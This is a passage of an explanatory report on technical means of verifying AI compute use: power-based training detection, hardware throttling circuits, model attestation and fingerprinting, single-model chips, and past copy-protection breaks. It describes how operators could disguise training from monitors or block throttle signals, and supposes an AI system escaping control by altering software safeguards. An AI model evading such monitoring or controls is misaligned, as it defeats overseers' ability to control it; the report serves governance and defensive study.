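The tests also burden honest users. The three computing tests raise power use and slow other work while they run. The memory test uses little power but leaves only a quarter of the H100's memory for the user's own models. These methods would work better for enforcing a rule that certain chips must stay idle, because the verifier would then only need to detect activity.

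### From one chip to a data centre

A probe on the power supply gives better evidence of what a chip is doing, but the verifier needs physical access to install it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would also have to protect the probe against tampering and probably keep staff on site. They tested a single H200, a version that plugs into an ordinary server and has its own power cable. Large training clusters mostly use GPUs mounted on shared boards, which may have no separate cable for the probe to clamp onto.

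At two bytes a sample, 10,000 probes would generate about 200 gigabytes of data a second at the full sampling rate, but less than one gigabyte at the lowest rate tested. Operators might also accept a slow probe more readily, because a fast one could expose the secrets of a company that had broken no rule. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to reconstruct models' designs and weights, and even users' text.

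Monitoring only some of the chips would be cheaper. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of a data centre's chips, 44 probes placed at random would have a 99% chance of monitoring at least one of those chips. But the operator can see where the probes are and use other chips for the run, so the verifier would have to move the probes unpredictably or monitor every chip.

A single meter on the building's power supply would cover every chip behind it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies this option with simulated data. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange gradients together, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second. These swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, N, while fluctuations that are unrelated between chips grow only as √N. With 10,000 chips, the swings should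 stand out 100 times more clearly against those fluctuations than they do with one chip.

The rhythm changes speed when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the detector has to follow it. The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

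V = (1/36) × max [Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here kⱼ is the frequency that the path follows in frame j, in steps of 1/16 Hz, and Lⱼ(kⱼ) is how far that frequency stands out from the others, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum penalises jumps between frequencies. A training run produces a strong, slowly drifting frequency and so a high score. Inference for many users produces scattered peaks, which a path can connect only by making jumps that lower its score.

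The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about three false alarms a day for the entire building, compared with about 88 a day for each chip with the built-in-sensor classifier.

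Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. When the program combined its results over a full day, it flagged 87% of the runs disguised this way, with about one false alarm per thousand days of permitted work. The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made training less effective. In an experiment with a small model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings. These figures are within the range of overheads that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on a real chip, although nobody has tested the disguise on a large model.

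The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements of data centres, but the researchers had to build the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Their program detects training by its regular rhythm, so it could raise false alarms on permitted work with a similar rhythm, such as large batches of inference or servers dedicated to reading prompts. The method doesn't cover training in which the chips don't work in step. Operators may also install equipment that smooths a data centre's power use to help the electricity grid, and this could remove the signal unless the verifier placed a meter between that equipment and the chips.

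Electricity companies can observe still larger areas, but in less detail. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts but cannot tell from its size whether the site is running AI. One estimate counts between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but it probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. This monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation and would not reveal a site that generates its own power.

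## Slowing chosen kinds of work in hardware

Telemetry and outside instruments can at best alert a verifier to suspect work. A verifier who trusted the alert could have the chip's power cut, but this would also stop any permitted work on the chip. A milder response is to keep the chip running but slow the suspect kind of work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff, Princeton University, 2026) proposes circuits that would do this by restricting the chip's memory system.

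The proposal is mainly meant to guard against an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Software safeguards run on the same computer as the model, which might learn to change them, so the proposal puts the limit in circuits that no software can reach. A regulator could also use these circuits against a company. Unlike chips weakened for export, whose limits the manufacturer sets permanently, these chips would run at full speed until someone triggered the limit.

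### Why prefill and decode need different things from memory

A GPU's arithmetic circuits can use data much faster than its main memory can supply it, so designers put smaller, faster memories in between. The chip simulated in the Princeton study, Nvidia's A100, has 108 compute units that share a 40-megabyte cache, called L2, which keeps copies of recently used data. Each unit also has its own small working store, called shared memory because the unit's threads share it. An on-chip network connects the units to L2, and L2 fetches whatever it lacks from main memory.

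Shrinking the cache slows prefill, the stage in which the chip processes the prompt, because the chip has to fetch the same numbers from main memory more often. In one example from the tests, a set of weights in the language model Mixtral-8x7B forms a matrix of 4,096 by 12,288 numbers, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. To process a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the chip multiplies that matrix by an input of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The software divides the result into 3,072 square tiles, 32 down and 96 across, and distributes them among the compute units. Each tile needs one strip of the input and one strip of the weights, so each strip of weights is used for 32 tiles and each strip of input for 96. The chip would read 0.13 gigabytes from main memory if it fetched each number once, but 6.4 gigabytes if it had no cache and had to fetch the strips again for every tile.

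In the decode test, the chip generates one token for each of 128 users. The result is a single row of 96 tiles, and each strip of weights is used for only one tile. The cache therefore holds little that the chip will soon need again, so shrinking it makes almost no difference.

Delay has the opposite effect. For M tokens and a weight matrix of K by N two-byte numbers, the chip performs at most

MNK / (MK + KN + MN)

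operations for each byte it moves to or from main memory. This comes to about 1,750 for the prefill example and 120 for decode. During prefill, the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits for a piece of data. During decode it soon runs out, and a longer wait for each request makes the whole job longer.

### Four limits out of ten

Ma and Forzani tried ten restrictions in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle. They cut each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level or, where the restriction was a delay, raised the delay to eight times normal. The workloads were matrix products and attention calculations in the sizes used by DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They chose four of the restrictions for their design.

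| Limit at its deepest setting | How it works | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 capacity | Blocks new data from 14 of every 16 places in the cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | Holds each request before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% |
| L2 response rate | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | Allows access to 4 memory banks at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% |

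Lowering the clock speed of the on-chip network slowed prefill even more, by 87%, and decode by 59%. Ma and Forzani left clock speeds out of the design because changing them affects too many kinds of work, though they consider clock speed a useful coarse control.

A chatbot needs both phases, and none of the four limits slows both severely. Suppose a service spends half its time on each. Cutting the L2 capacity to an eighth would make the prefill half take five times as long but barely change the other half, so the service would still run at about a third of its normal speed. A controller would have to add the delay limit to bring it down to a fifth.

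The combined effect of two limits is hard to predict from their separate effects. If two limits that each halve the speed acted independently, a quarter of the speed would remain. Most pairs slowed the work less than this kind of calculation predicts, because one bottleneck hid the effect of the other. A few slowed it more. For instance, prefill depends more on main memory when the L2 cache is smaller, so slowing main memory then reduces its speed more than it would with a full-size cache.

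Each limit switches on in one cycle. In the prefill tests, the chip settled at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles for the limit on shared-memory access, 5,000 to 7,000 for the response rate and 80,000 for L2 capacity. The capacity limit takes longest because data already in the blocked parts of the cache remains usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a unit error. The paper gives no settling time for the delay limit because the lost time shows up mostly at the end of the calculation.

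The extra circuitry is tiny. Ma and Forzani count flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits: 5,120 for the capacity limit, 10,400 for the response rate, 10,680 for the delay and none for shared-memory access. Together these would use about a thousandth of one percent of the A100's 54 billion transistors. The designs also adapt mechanisms chip makers already know, such as an Intel feature that reserves parts of a cache for important programs. Designing and testing the circuits would probably cost a vendor more than the chip space they occupy.

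### Five times as many chips, or five times as long

A chip slowed by 80% does a fifth of the work in the same time, so the operator needs five times as many chips or five times as long. At a fifth of their normal speed, 5,000 H100s would take 29 days instead of six to complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Finishing in six days would take 25,000 slowed chips. If the slowdown began halfway through the run, the second half would take about 15 days and the whole run about 18. Triggering the slowdown late therefore loses much of the delay, and triggering it after the run has finished has no effect.

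An operator with spare chips might accept such a delay. Ma and Forzani worry about an AI agent doing harm in real time, and there the delay could matter more because it would give people longer to investigate. They also point out that an AI system could keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model, which they count as a success because the weaker model is less dangerous.

The 80% figure comes from single calculations. For whole models, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated times of the five main calculations in a layer, and the totals followed the same pattern. Attention during decode was much less sensitive to L2 delay because main memory already limits its speed. It made up a small part of the total in these tests, where the stored texts averaged 2,048 tokens. Its running time grows in proportion to text length, so the delay limit would probably slow work on long documents by less than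 80%.

The figure also applies to software that nobody had rewritten for the restricted chip. Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting would gain little, because the programs they used already divide work efficiently and the restricted resource sets a physical limit on speed. This is plausible for the deepest cuts, but they did not have anyone try to rewrite the programs. DeepSeek's reported success in training on chips with slower links is a reason for caution. Adapting software is also getting easier. The 2026 programme of the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA 2026) includes a paper from Meta on using AI agents to write low-level code for its various AI chips.

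### Selectivity without recognition

Ma and Forzani call the limits "workload-selective" because the same cut slows some programs much more than others. The circuits do not identify the program, so something else must determine when to switch them on. The paper sketches two options, a classifier on the chip that monitors the model's behaviour or a cryptographically signed order from a trusted authority. The classifier would require advances in understanding how models work internally. Ma's undated research statement, *Research & Personal Interests*, lists the "footprint" of AI programs on hardware as a subject for future work.

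The classifiers built on chip sensors could trigger a limit, but their false alarms would slow permitted work. With about 88 false alarms a day on a chip doing only permitted work, a limit that stayed on for 15 minutes after each one could be active for up to 22 hours a day. Unlike an off-switch, a limit can be set more mildly to reduce this harm. A verifier could halve a chip's speed on weak evidence and cut it further as the evidence grew. The response-rate limit suits this approach best, since each step reduces prefill speed by roughly 15% to 20%. The capacity limit is harder to adjust finely, because it has little effect until the data no longer fits in the cache and then a large one.

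Even a perfectly timed limit would slow permitted work with the same pattern of memory use. Each cut affected the matrix products of all three language models almost identically, so the circuits could not slow an unapproved model while sparing an approved one on the same chip. Their effect depends on the shape of the calculation, including how many tokens are processed together. When Ma and Forzani varied that number from 128 to 4,096, the delay limit worked best on small batches and the other three limits worked best on large ones, with the change between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A controller would therefore need to know the mix of requests a chip was handling to choose the right limit.

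The results for non-AI work are encouraging but narrow. Ma and Forzani ran six of Nvidia's sample programs, covering scientific computing, graphics and file-format conversion. The three L2 limits slowed all six far less than the language-model calculations they targeted. The shared-memory limit did the same for all but FDTD3d, a scientific program that also relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off compute units, the simplest alternative, slowed nearly everything.

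Six sample programs at their default settings can't represent what runs in a data centre. Some scientific software, like prefill, spends most of its time multiplying large matrices and would probably slow down as much. The L2 limits apply to the entire chip, which is also a problem when customers share one. Only the shared-memory limit could slow some compute units and not others. It also had the fewest side effects on the rest of the memory system during prefill, so it is the better choice for a shared chip even though it slows the target less.

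A second paper announced for ISCA 2026, *Differential architecture: Hardware mechanisms to limit the performance of targeted applications*, appears from its title to bear directly on whether hardware can slow chosen workloads without slowing others. ISCA's pre-conference main programme does not list the paper, and its tests and results do not appear to be public.

### Training was not tested

All the AI workloads in the Princeton simulations were inference, so the results don't show how well these limits would enforce a cap on training. Apart from the weight update, a training step consists mainly of large matrix products like those in prefill, so a smaller L2 cache would probably slow most of the step about as much as it slows prefill. The weight update reuses hardly any data, so a smaller cache should slow it much less.

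If that is right, a chip with its cache cut to an eighth would resemble the H20, the export chip that is poor at training and good at generating text. A regulator might accept such a chip at a site that only generates text. But the chip would read prompts at a fifth of its normal speed, and every chatbot has to read prompts. The operator could send the prompt reading to unrestricted chips, but the regulator would then have to check that those chips were not being used for training.

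The simulations also covered only one GPU at a time. Large training runs depend on fast links between chips, and none of the ten restrictions affected those links. Limits on communication between chips, such as the slow cables that Scher and colleagues suggest, rely on a different distinction between training and inference. Nobody has published a test of the two kinds of limit together.

### An assumption about the chip itself

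In Ma and Forzani's threat model, the AI system can run any code on the host computer and rewrite its own programs, and a human accomplice may have physical access to the chip. They assume, however, that neither can alter the hardware on the chip. They did not test this assumption, and could not have done so in a simulator. The assumption is reasonable for a cloud customer or an AI agent confined to software, but weaker for a state that can open chips in a laboratory or tamper with their manufacture.

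The signal that switches on the limit also needs protection. A signal from outside the chip has to pass through equipment the operator may control, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an adversary might try to intercept or block it. A signature would stop the operator from forging a signal but not from blocking one. In the paper's design, the chip normally runs at full speed, so it stays unrestricted if the signal never arrives.

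No manufacturer has made a chip with these limits. The closest step is Malek's undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), which first developed the shared-memory limit. Malek designed and evaluated it in the kind of code from which engineers produce circuits. The other three limits are proposed designs that have been tested only in a simulator. Ma and Forzani expect the same approach to work on newer GPUs, which have similar memory systems, but say that the size of the effects and the ranking of the limits may change. A vendor would have to build the circuits into future chips, and the GPUs already in data centres would not have them.

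## Allowing only approved models to run

The memory limits that Ma and Forzani simulated can't separate an approved model from an unapproved one, so a regulator who wants chips to run only approved models has to identify the model itself. The regulator can check the exact values of the model's weights, or look for a fingerprint in the model's outputs or in the work the chip does to run it.

### Hashes and signatures

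A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called the file's hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits (32 bytes), and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits in the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so those 32 bytes are enough to identify a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

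A regulator could store the hashes of all approved models on every chip, but would then have to update every chip for each new model. Digital signatures avoid this. The approver signs the model's hash with a private key and publishes the signature alongside the model, while the chip stores only the matching public key. Before running the model, the chip would check that

Verify(K, H(w), s) = true

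where w is the file of weights, H the hash function, s the signature and K the approver's public key. The approver could add new models without touching the chips.

The check takes time only when the chip loads a model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. At one byte each, two trillion weights fill two terabytes, and a processor hashing two gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes to hash them. A hundred such processors could hash separate pieces in ten seconds and then hash the list of results.

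A chip that strictly enforced this rule would also block training, without needing a classifier. Training changes the weights at every step, so the model would stop matching its signature after the first update. The rule would even stop the text generation in a reinforcement-learning run, because the updated weights would be unsigned. To enforce the rule, though, the chip would have to recheck the signature whenever the weights changed and stop programs from altering them between checks. Today's GPUs are far from able to do this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity and no built-in oversight of what it runs.

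### From the chip's key to a signed report

Current data-centre GPUs do offer attestation, although it doesn't stop a machine from running unapproved software. It works in five steps:

1. During manufacture, the vendor places a unique private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code in its circuits checks the vendor's signature on the firmware and runs only genuine versions. This is called secure boot.
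3. The chip hashes the software it loads and keeps the results, known as measurements.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it with its private key. The number shows that the report is new.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.

A GPU takes its instructions from an ordinary processor, so the verifier needs a report from each. The processor runs the application in a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. Anthropic notes that even the operating system's core can't read the environment's memory. According to *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* by Phala, which sells such services, the GPU's report covers items such as the firmware version, the secure boot status and a hash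 of the loaded GPU program. The processor's report covers the boot loader, the operating system and the application or its container, a package holding the application and the files it needs.

None of these items is the model. The weights reach the GPU as data, and attestation covers them only if the application has been written to check them. Many systems build up a single measurement from a sequence of components:

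mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the next component to load, mᵢ₋₁ is the measurement so far, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If c₁ is the boot loader, c₂ the operating system and c₃ the application, the application can add the weights as c₄. The final value depends on all four, and no later component can erase the record of an earlier one. Alternatively, the application can contain the approved hash and load only weights that match it. Either way, the verifier has to inspect the application's code once to check that it does this, and can then recognise the application by its hash.

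Companies already use attestation to control where a model runs. A design presented at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, keeps the weights encrypted until a key service has checked the machine's attestation reports, and decrypts them only inside the protected area. The developer can install a model in a customer's data centre without letting the customer's staff copy it. But the design doesn't stop the customer from running unapproved models, which is what a regulator wants to prevent. Someone who downloads an open model needs no key, and can run it with the GPU's protected mode switched off.

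Tinfoil (2026), another seller of confidential computing, argues that attestation lets an auditor and an AI company agree on a computation without trusting each other. Both must still trust the chip's vendor, whose firmware outsiders can't inspect. Researchers have also broken attestation on real hardware, so a valid report is not conclusive.

Even a perfect report covers only the machine that sent it. Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs and 990 return valid reports for an approved model. The other ten may be faulty, switched off, or running something forbidden. The verifier would need a complete list of the operator's chips and would have to treat a missing report as a possible violation.

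*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a check outside the chips, using devices that hash all traffic on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data, which a separate facility would check without revealing it. If the operator claimed that an approved model had produced an answer, the facility could presumably run the model again and compare the outputs. Hashes can't reveal messages hidden in the timing or form of the traffic, so the design also includes a gateway to remove them. The design requires control of every cable, though not a processor that both sides trust.

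### What the protection costs

The protected mode on GPUs slows large models very little. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the data that passes between the processor and the GPU, and larger models spend more time computing for each byte they exchange. In Phala's *Benchmark Overview*, models such as Llama 3.1 70B approached 99% of their normal speed. This figure comes from a vendor, but the explanation for the small slowdown is sound.

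Audits can be slower. In a project for the think tank Pour Demain, Tinfoil tested software that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. Taking the readings reduced speed by a few percentage points at most. The larger slowdown came from a mode in which the processor sends the GPU many small commands instead of prepared batches. Chugh explains in *gpu confidential computing bounce buffers arithmetic intensity* that the protected mode encrypts and signs commands as well as data, so the delays from many small exchanges add up. Tinfoil judged the result good enough for the audit and expects better software to recover some of the speed.

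Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can also prove which model produced an answer, and they don't need special hardware. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown from these proofs at several orders of magnitude. If the slowdown were a factor of 1,000, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours.

### Recognising a model by its answers

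Customers who pay for a particular model have a problem similar to the regulator's, because the seller could secretly substitute a cheaper one. *How to Verify an LLM API Is Real* describes a test for this that Tomáš Bruckner published in July 2026. Each language model favours certain numbers when asked repeatedly to pick one between 1 and 100, and a few hundred one-word answers are enough to compare the seller's model with the advertised one.

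The number of answers limits how small a difference the test can detect. If a model picks 42 with probability p, the share of 42s in n answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 20% and n = 300, that is 2.3 percentage points. A retrained copy that picked 42 22% of the time would look the same on that number, although the other 99 numbers might still reveal the difference.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested such methods against sellers who try to avoid detection and found them unreliable. Statistical tests on text needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions. Tests on the probabilities that a model assigns to each word failed because the same model gives slightly different values from run to run in commercial use. The paper recommends trusted execution environments instead.

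These tests can also wrongly flag honest sellers. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that a provider's hidden instructions to a model can change its text enough for a test to identify the wrong model. Many services for AI agents also discard the text when the model uses a tool and pass on only the action. *AgentProv* therefore looks for a fingerprint in how a model uses tools. A regulator would face both kinds of error, and an operator could also send the regulator's test questions to the approved model and everything else to another.

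### WAVE and the size of a model

A monitor inside the machine could watch the calculation instead of relying on answers. WAVE (Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with performance counters, which record events in the chip such as arithmetic operations and bytes read from memory. According to its public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, it tests a claim about a model's size, not its identity.

Suppose a model represents each token as a list of h numbers. In a common design, each layer begins by multiplying that list by three h-by-h matrices of weights. If every weight takes two bytes, the chip must read about 6h² bytes for this step to generate a token. A measurement of 101 megabytes implies that h is about 4,096, and 57 megabytes implies 3,072. A layer of this design has roughly 12h² weights in total, so a model with 32 layers and h = 4,096 has about 6.4 billion weights.

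Real readings are less tidy, so WAVE searches for a model that fits the counters but violates the claimed size limit. If it finds one, it rejects the claim. Xu and colleagues tested minimum sizes on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, using an H100 and two gaming GPUs. Each claimed minimum was either 25% below the model's true size, so WAVE should accept it, or 25% above, so WAVE should reject it. They tested maximum sizes in the same way, including 13 cases in which an operator had rearranged the calculation to make the model look smaller. Tests with 25% margins don't show whether WAVE would detect a model only 10% over the limit.

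Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy and an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%. Both figures need some caution. WAVE's project page gives neither, and Rahman and Tajdari cite the WAVE paper under a different title. They also describe WAVE's task as separating families of inference work, which doesn't match the size tests in WAVE's code.

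If the overhead figures are accurate, a monitored request takes 13 to 54 times as long as usual. That is too slow for a commercial service to monitor every request, but a verifier could check a random sample, provided the operator could not tell which requests the verifier had chosen. Monitoring one request in 10,000 would add at most about 0.5% to total computing time.

WAVE also conflicts with attestation on current hardware. Chugh writes that Nvidia's protected mode switches off all performance counters, because an attacker could use them to learn about a customer's data. Nvidia has a separate mode for developers who need the counters, but it is meant for testing, not for protecting secrets. A verifier must therefore choose between a signed report on the software and a detailed view of the calculation.

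### An approved model and a retrained copy

Suppose a regulator approves a customer-service model with 8 billion weights. One company corrects one faulty weight. Another rounds all the weights from 16 bits to 8 so the model can run on cheaper chips. A criminal group retrains the model to write convincing fraudulent messages.

A hash check rejects all three copies. A size check accepts the criminals' harmful version, because retraining leaves the matrices the same size. But if the verifier doesn't know about the rounding, the size check might reject the harmless rounded copy, because it needs only half as many bytes from memory.

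| Change to the approved model | Hash of the weights | Size check | Test of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight corrected | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | Rejects | May reject | Probably accepts |
| Model retrained for fraud | Rejects | Accepts | Uncertain |
| Small add-on trained for fraud | Accepts, unless it covers the add-on | Probably accepts | Uncertain |
| Much smaller model substituted | Rejects | Rejects | Probably rejects |
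| No change, but users commit fraud | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The hash is the better test of identity, and its strictness is manageable if developers submit every version they want to release. The corrected and rounded copies could each get their own signature. But the approver would have to decide how much testing a small change needs, since a hash shows that two files differ but not by how much.

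The last row is harder to fix. The criminals could use the unmodified approved model to write polite payment reminders and send them to people who owe nothing. The weights and calculations would be the same as for an honest business, and whether the messages are fraudulent depends on facts outside the chip. The approver can test a model for dangerous abilities before signing it, but can't foresee every tool users will connect to it or how much computing they will use for each answer.

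MIRI suggests attesting both the model and the software that handles requests to it. That software could require every request to pass through access controls, a safety filter and an audit log. The attestation report would then show that the filter was running, but not that its decisions were correct.

### Chips with one model built in

In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip whose circuits contain the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a technology demonstrator with about 53 billion transistors. The owner can't load a different model, so the chip restricts inference to one model without hashes, signatures or a monitor. It can't do ordinary training either, because training has to change the weights.

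The chip is very fast because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory. Taalas reports a speed of almost 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares this with about 2,000 on Cerebras chips and 600 on Groq chips running the same model. The technology site CNX Software (2026) reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power. A buyer might therefore choose a fixed chip for commercial reasons, which is true of few other restrictions a regulator could impose.

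Owners can still alter the model's behaviour. CNX Software notes that the HC1 has an adjustable context window, the amount of text the model can take into account, and supports low-rank adaptation. This method adds two small matrices, A and B, to a fixed matrix W, so that the layer computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, then A and B together contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. Developers routinely use additions of this size to change a model's style, knowledge or willingness to refuse requests. They can train the additions on ordinary GPUs and load them onto the chip. A regulator who wanted the HC1 to run only the approved model would also have to control these additions, by removing the chip's support for them or by requiring them to be signed.

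The built-in model also differs from the one Meta published. Taalas describes its weights as "aggressively quantized", mixing 3-bit and 6-bit numbers (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). An approver would need to test this version separately, since rounding the weights this heavily can affect a model's abilities and safeguards.

The main commercial drawback is that the chip's weights are permanent. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. A buyer who wants a newer model needs a new chip, and a regulator who discovers a serious flaw can't repair the weights in chips already in use, though a low-rank addition might help. The model is also small. At 8 billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips.

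Fixed chips don't restrict operators who can also keep ordinary GPUs, so they could be most useful under a treaty that limited general-purpose chips. A country could then run approved models cheaply without owning hardware that could train new ones, and inspectors could check the type of chip instead of the software on it.

### Who would keep the list

The vendor, a national regulator or an international body could hold the key used to approve models. Vendors already sign firmware, so they could start soonest, but their interests differ from the public's. In their report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, O'Gara and colleagues prefer government oversight because commercial pressure may lead companies to release models without enough testing. They also want countries to coordinate, so that companies can't move to wherever the rules are weakest.

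The power to approve models could be split among several bodies. Chips could require signatures from any three of five approvers, so a thief who stole one key could not approve a model, and no single government could approve or block one alone. This would slow decisions. A developer who updated a model every two weeks in four number formats would need 104 approvals a year, each signed by at least three bodies.

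Withdrawing an approval is harder than granting one, because a signature stays valid for as long as chips accept the key. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the approvers would have to send every chip a list of withdrawn models, and a chip without a network connection would never receive it. They could instead issue signatures that expire after, say, 90 days. The chip would then need a clock that its operator can't turn back, and the operator would depend on regular renewals, much as with a licence for the chip itself.

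An approval system could hurt competition by favouring companies with lawyers and established models. Chip vendors could benefit too. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who link gaming GPUs together for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms, and suggest that vendors might welcome technology that keeps each product to its intended market. A vendor that controlled the list of approved models could also favour its partners' models.

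O'Gara and colleagues argue, in response to concerns about overreach, that the rules can target a small part of the industry. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. However, universities and start-ups use the same chips, often by renting them. A regulator could exempt models below a certain size, so that small models would need no signature and the monitor would check only for large ones. WAVE's test of maximum size would suit this rule well, but vendors would have to make a few counters available in the protected mode.

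Privacy is easier to protect, at least from the verifier, because an attestation report contains hashes instead of prompts, answers or weights. MIRI argues that compulsory filters could prevent misuse without anyone reading users' conversations. O'Gara and colleagues add that auditors could evaluate a model inside protected hardware without seeing its weights. A central collection of reports would still reveal which models each company uses, and when. Officials could also refuse to approve a model because it criticises the government, which encryption can't prevent. Developers would need published criteria and a right of appeal to a court that the approver doesn't control.

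## How long attestation and copy protection have held

A rule that only approved models may run would depend on signed reports from hardware in the operator's possession. Other industries have long sold products with protections that some buyers wanted to break. Film studios sold encrypted discs, console makers sold machines that ran only licensed games, and chip makers now sell processors meant to protect data from whoever runs the computer. Two of these protections lasted more than ten years, but Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining stayed fully effective for just 18 days after launch.

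### Discs and screens

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted films on DVD, which went on sale in 1996. Its 40-bit keys have about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing ten million a second could try them all in 31 hours. In October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a free program that decrypted commercial DVDs. The film industry couldn't repair CSS, because it had no workable way to withdraw leaked keys, and discs with new encryption would not have played on the players people already owned.

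The successor for high-definition discs, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as its predecessor's. It held for nine months after the first HD DVD players went on sale in March 2006. That December, an anonymous programmer published BackupHDDVD, which decrypted any disc whose key the user could supply. The encryption was sound, but every player had to contain keys to work, and its owner could look for them. By February 2007, hobbyists had published a single key that could decrypt every disc then on sale.

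AACS did allow repair. Each new disc carried a block of data from which a player could calculate the disc's key, unless the licensing body had excluded that player. Excluding r players took at most 2r − 1 entries, so 199 entries could exclude 100 compromised players, however many others were in use. Players didn't need an internet connection for this. The licensing body replaced the published key on discs due in late May 2007, but someone published the replacement about a week before those discs reached the shops. The old key would always decrypt older discs, since nobody could change the data on them.

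High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. The two devices may come from different makers, and they have to agree on a key without any earlier contact. In the first version, released in 2000, each device had a public identity, which was a list of 40 zeros and ones, and private keys calculated from a secret table M. Devices with identities a and b both arrived at

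K = aᵀMb = bᵀMa

The two expressions are equal because M is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. If a device's private keys leaked, the licensing body could blacklist its identity. Researchers warned in 2001 that the design was weak, and in September 2010 an anonymous person posted M online. Anyone could then calculate valid keys for any identity, including invented ones, so the blacklist no longer worked. Intel confirmed that M was genuine and threatened legal action against anyone who built devices with it. Later versions of HDCP use a different design, but older televisions still need the original.

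### Game consoles

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. In January 2010 a hacker published a way to take control of a console, but it required work on each console's hardware. That December, other researchers announced that a mistake in how Sony signed its software had let them calculate the company's private signing key. Anyone could now sign programs that existing consoles accepted as Sony's. Sony changed its keys in an update, but consoles without the update still accepted programs signed with the old ones.

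The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017. Nintendo fixed several early flaws through updates, but in April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of the console's Nvidia chip, which no update can change. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by then. It fixed the flaw only in new consoles, much as Nvidia had to do with its mining limiter.

The copy protection on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted far longer. The console launched in November 2013 and for years ran only officially signed games, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). Hobbyists found a lesser software flaw in 2024, which Microsoft fixed with an update. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't repair the flaw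 he used because it is in permanent code on the chip.

This ended a run of 12 years and 4 months, but only for the original model. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the later One S and One X are not affected, and that the break requires difficult hardware work on each console. Pure Xbox (2026) attributes the long run to deliberate effort by Microsoft, whose engineer Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk how the team had improved on earlier consoles. The console's successor had been on sale for more than five years when the protection failed.

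### Attestation before the physical attacks of 2025

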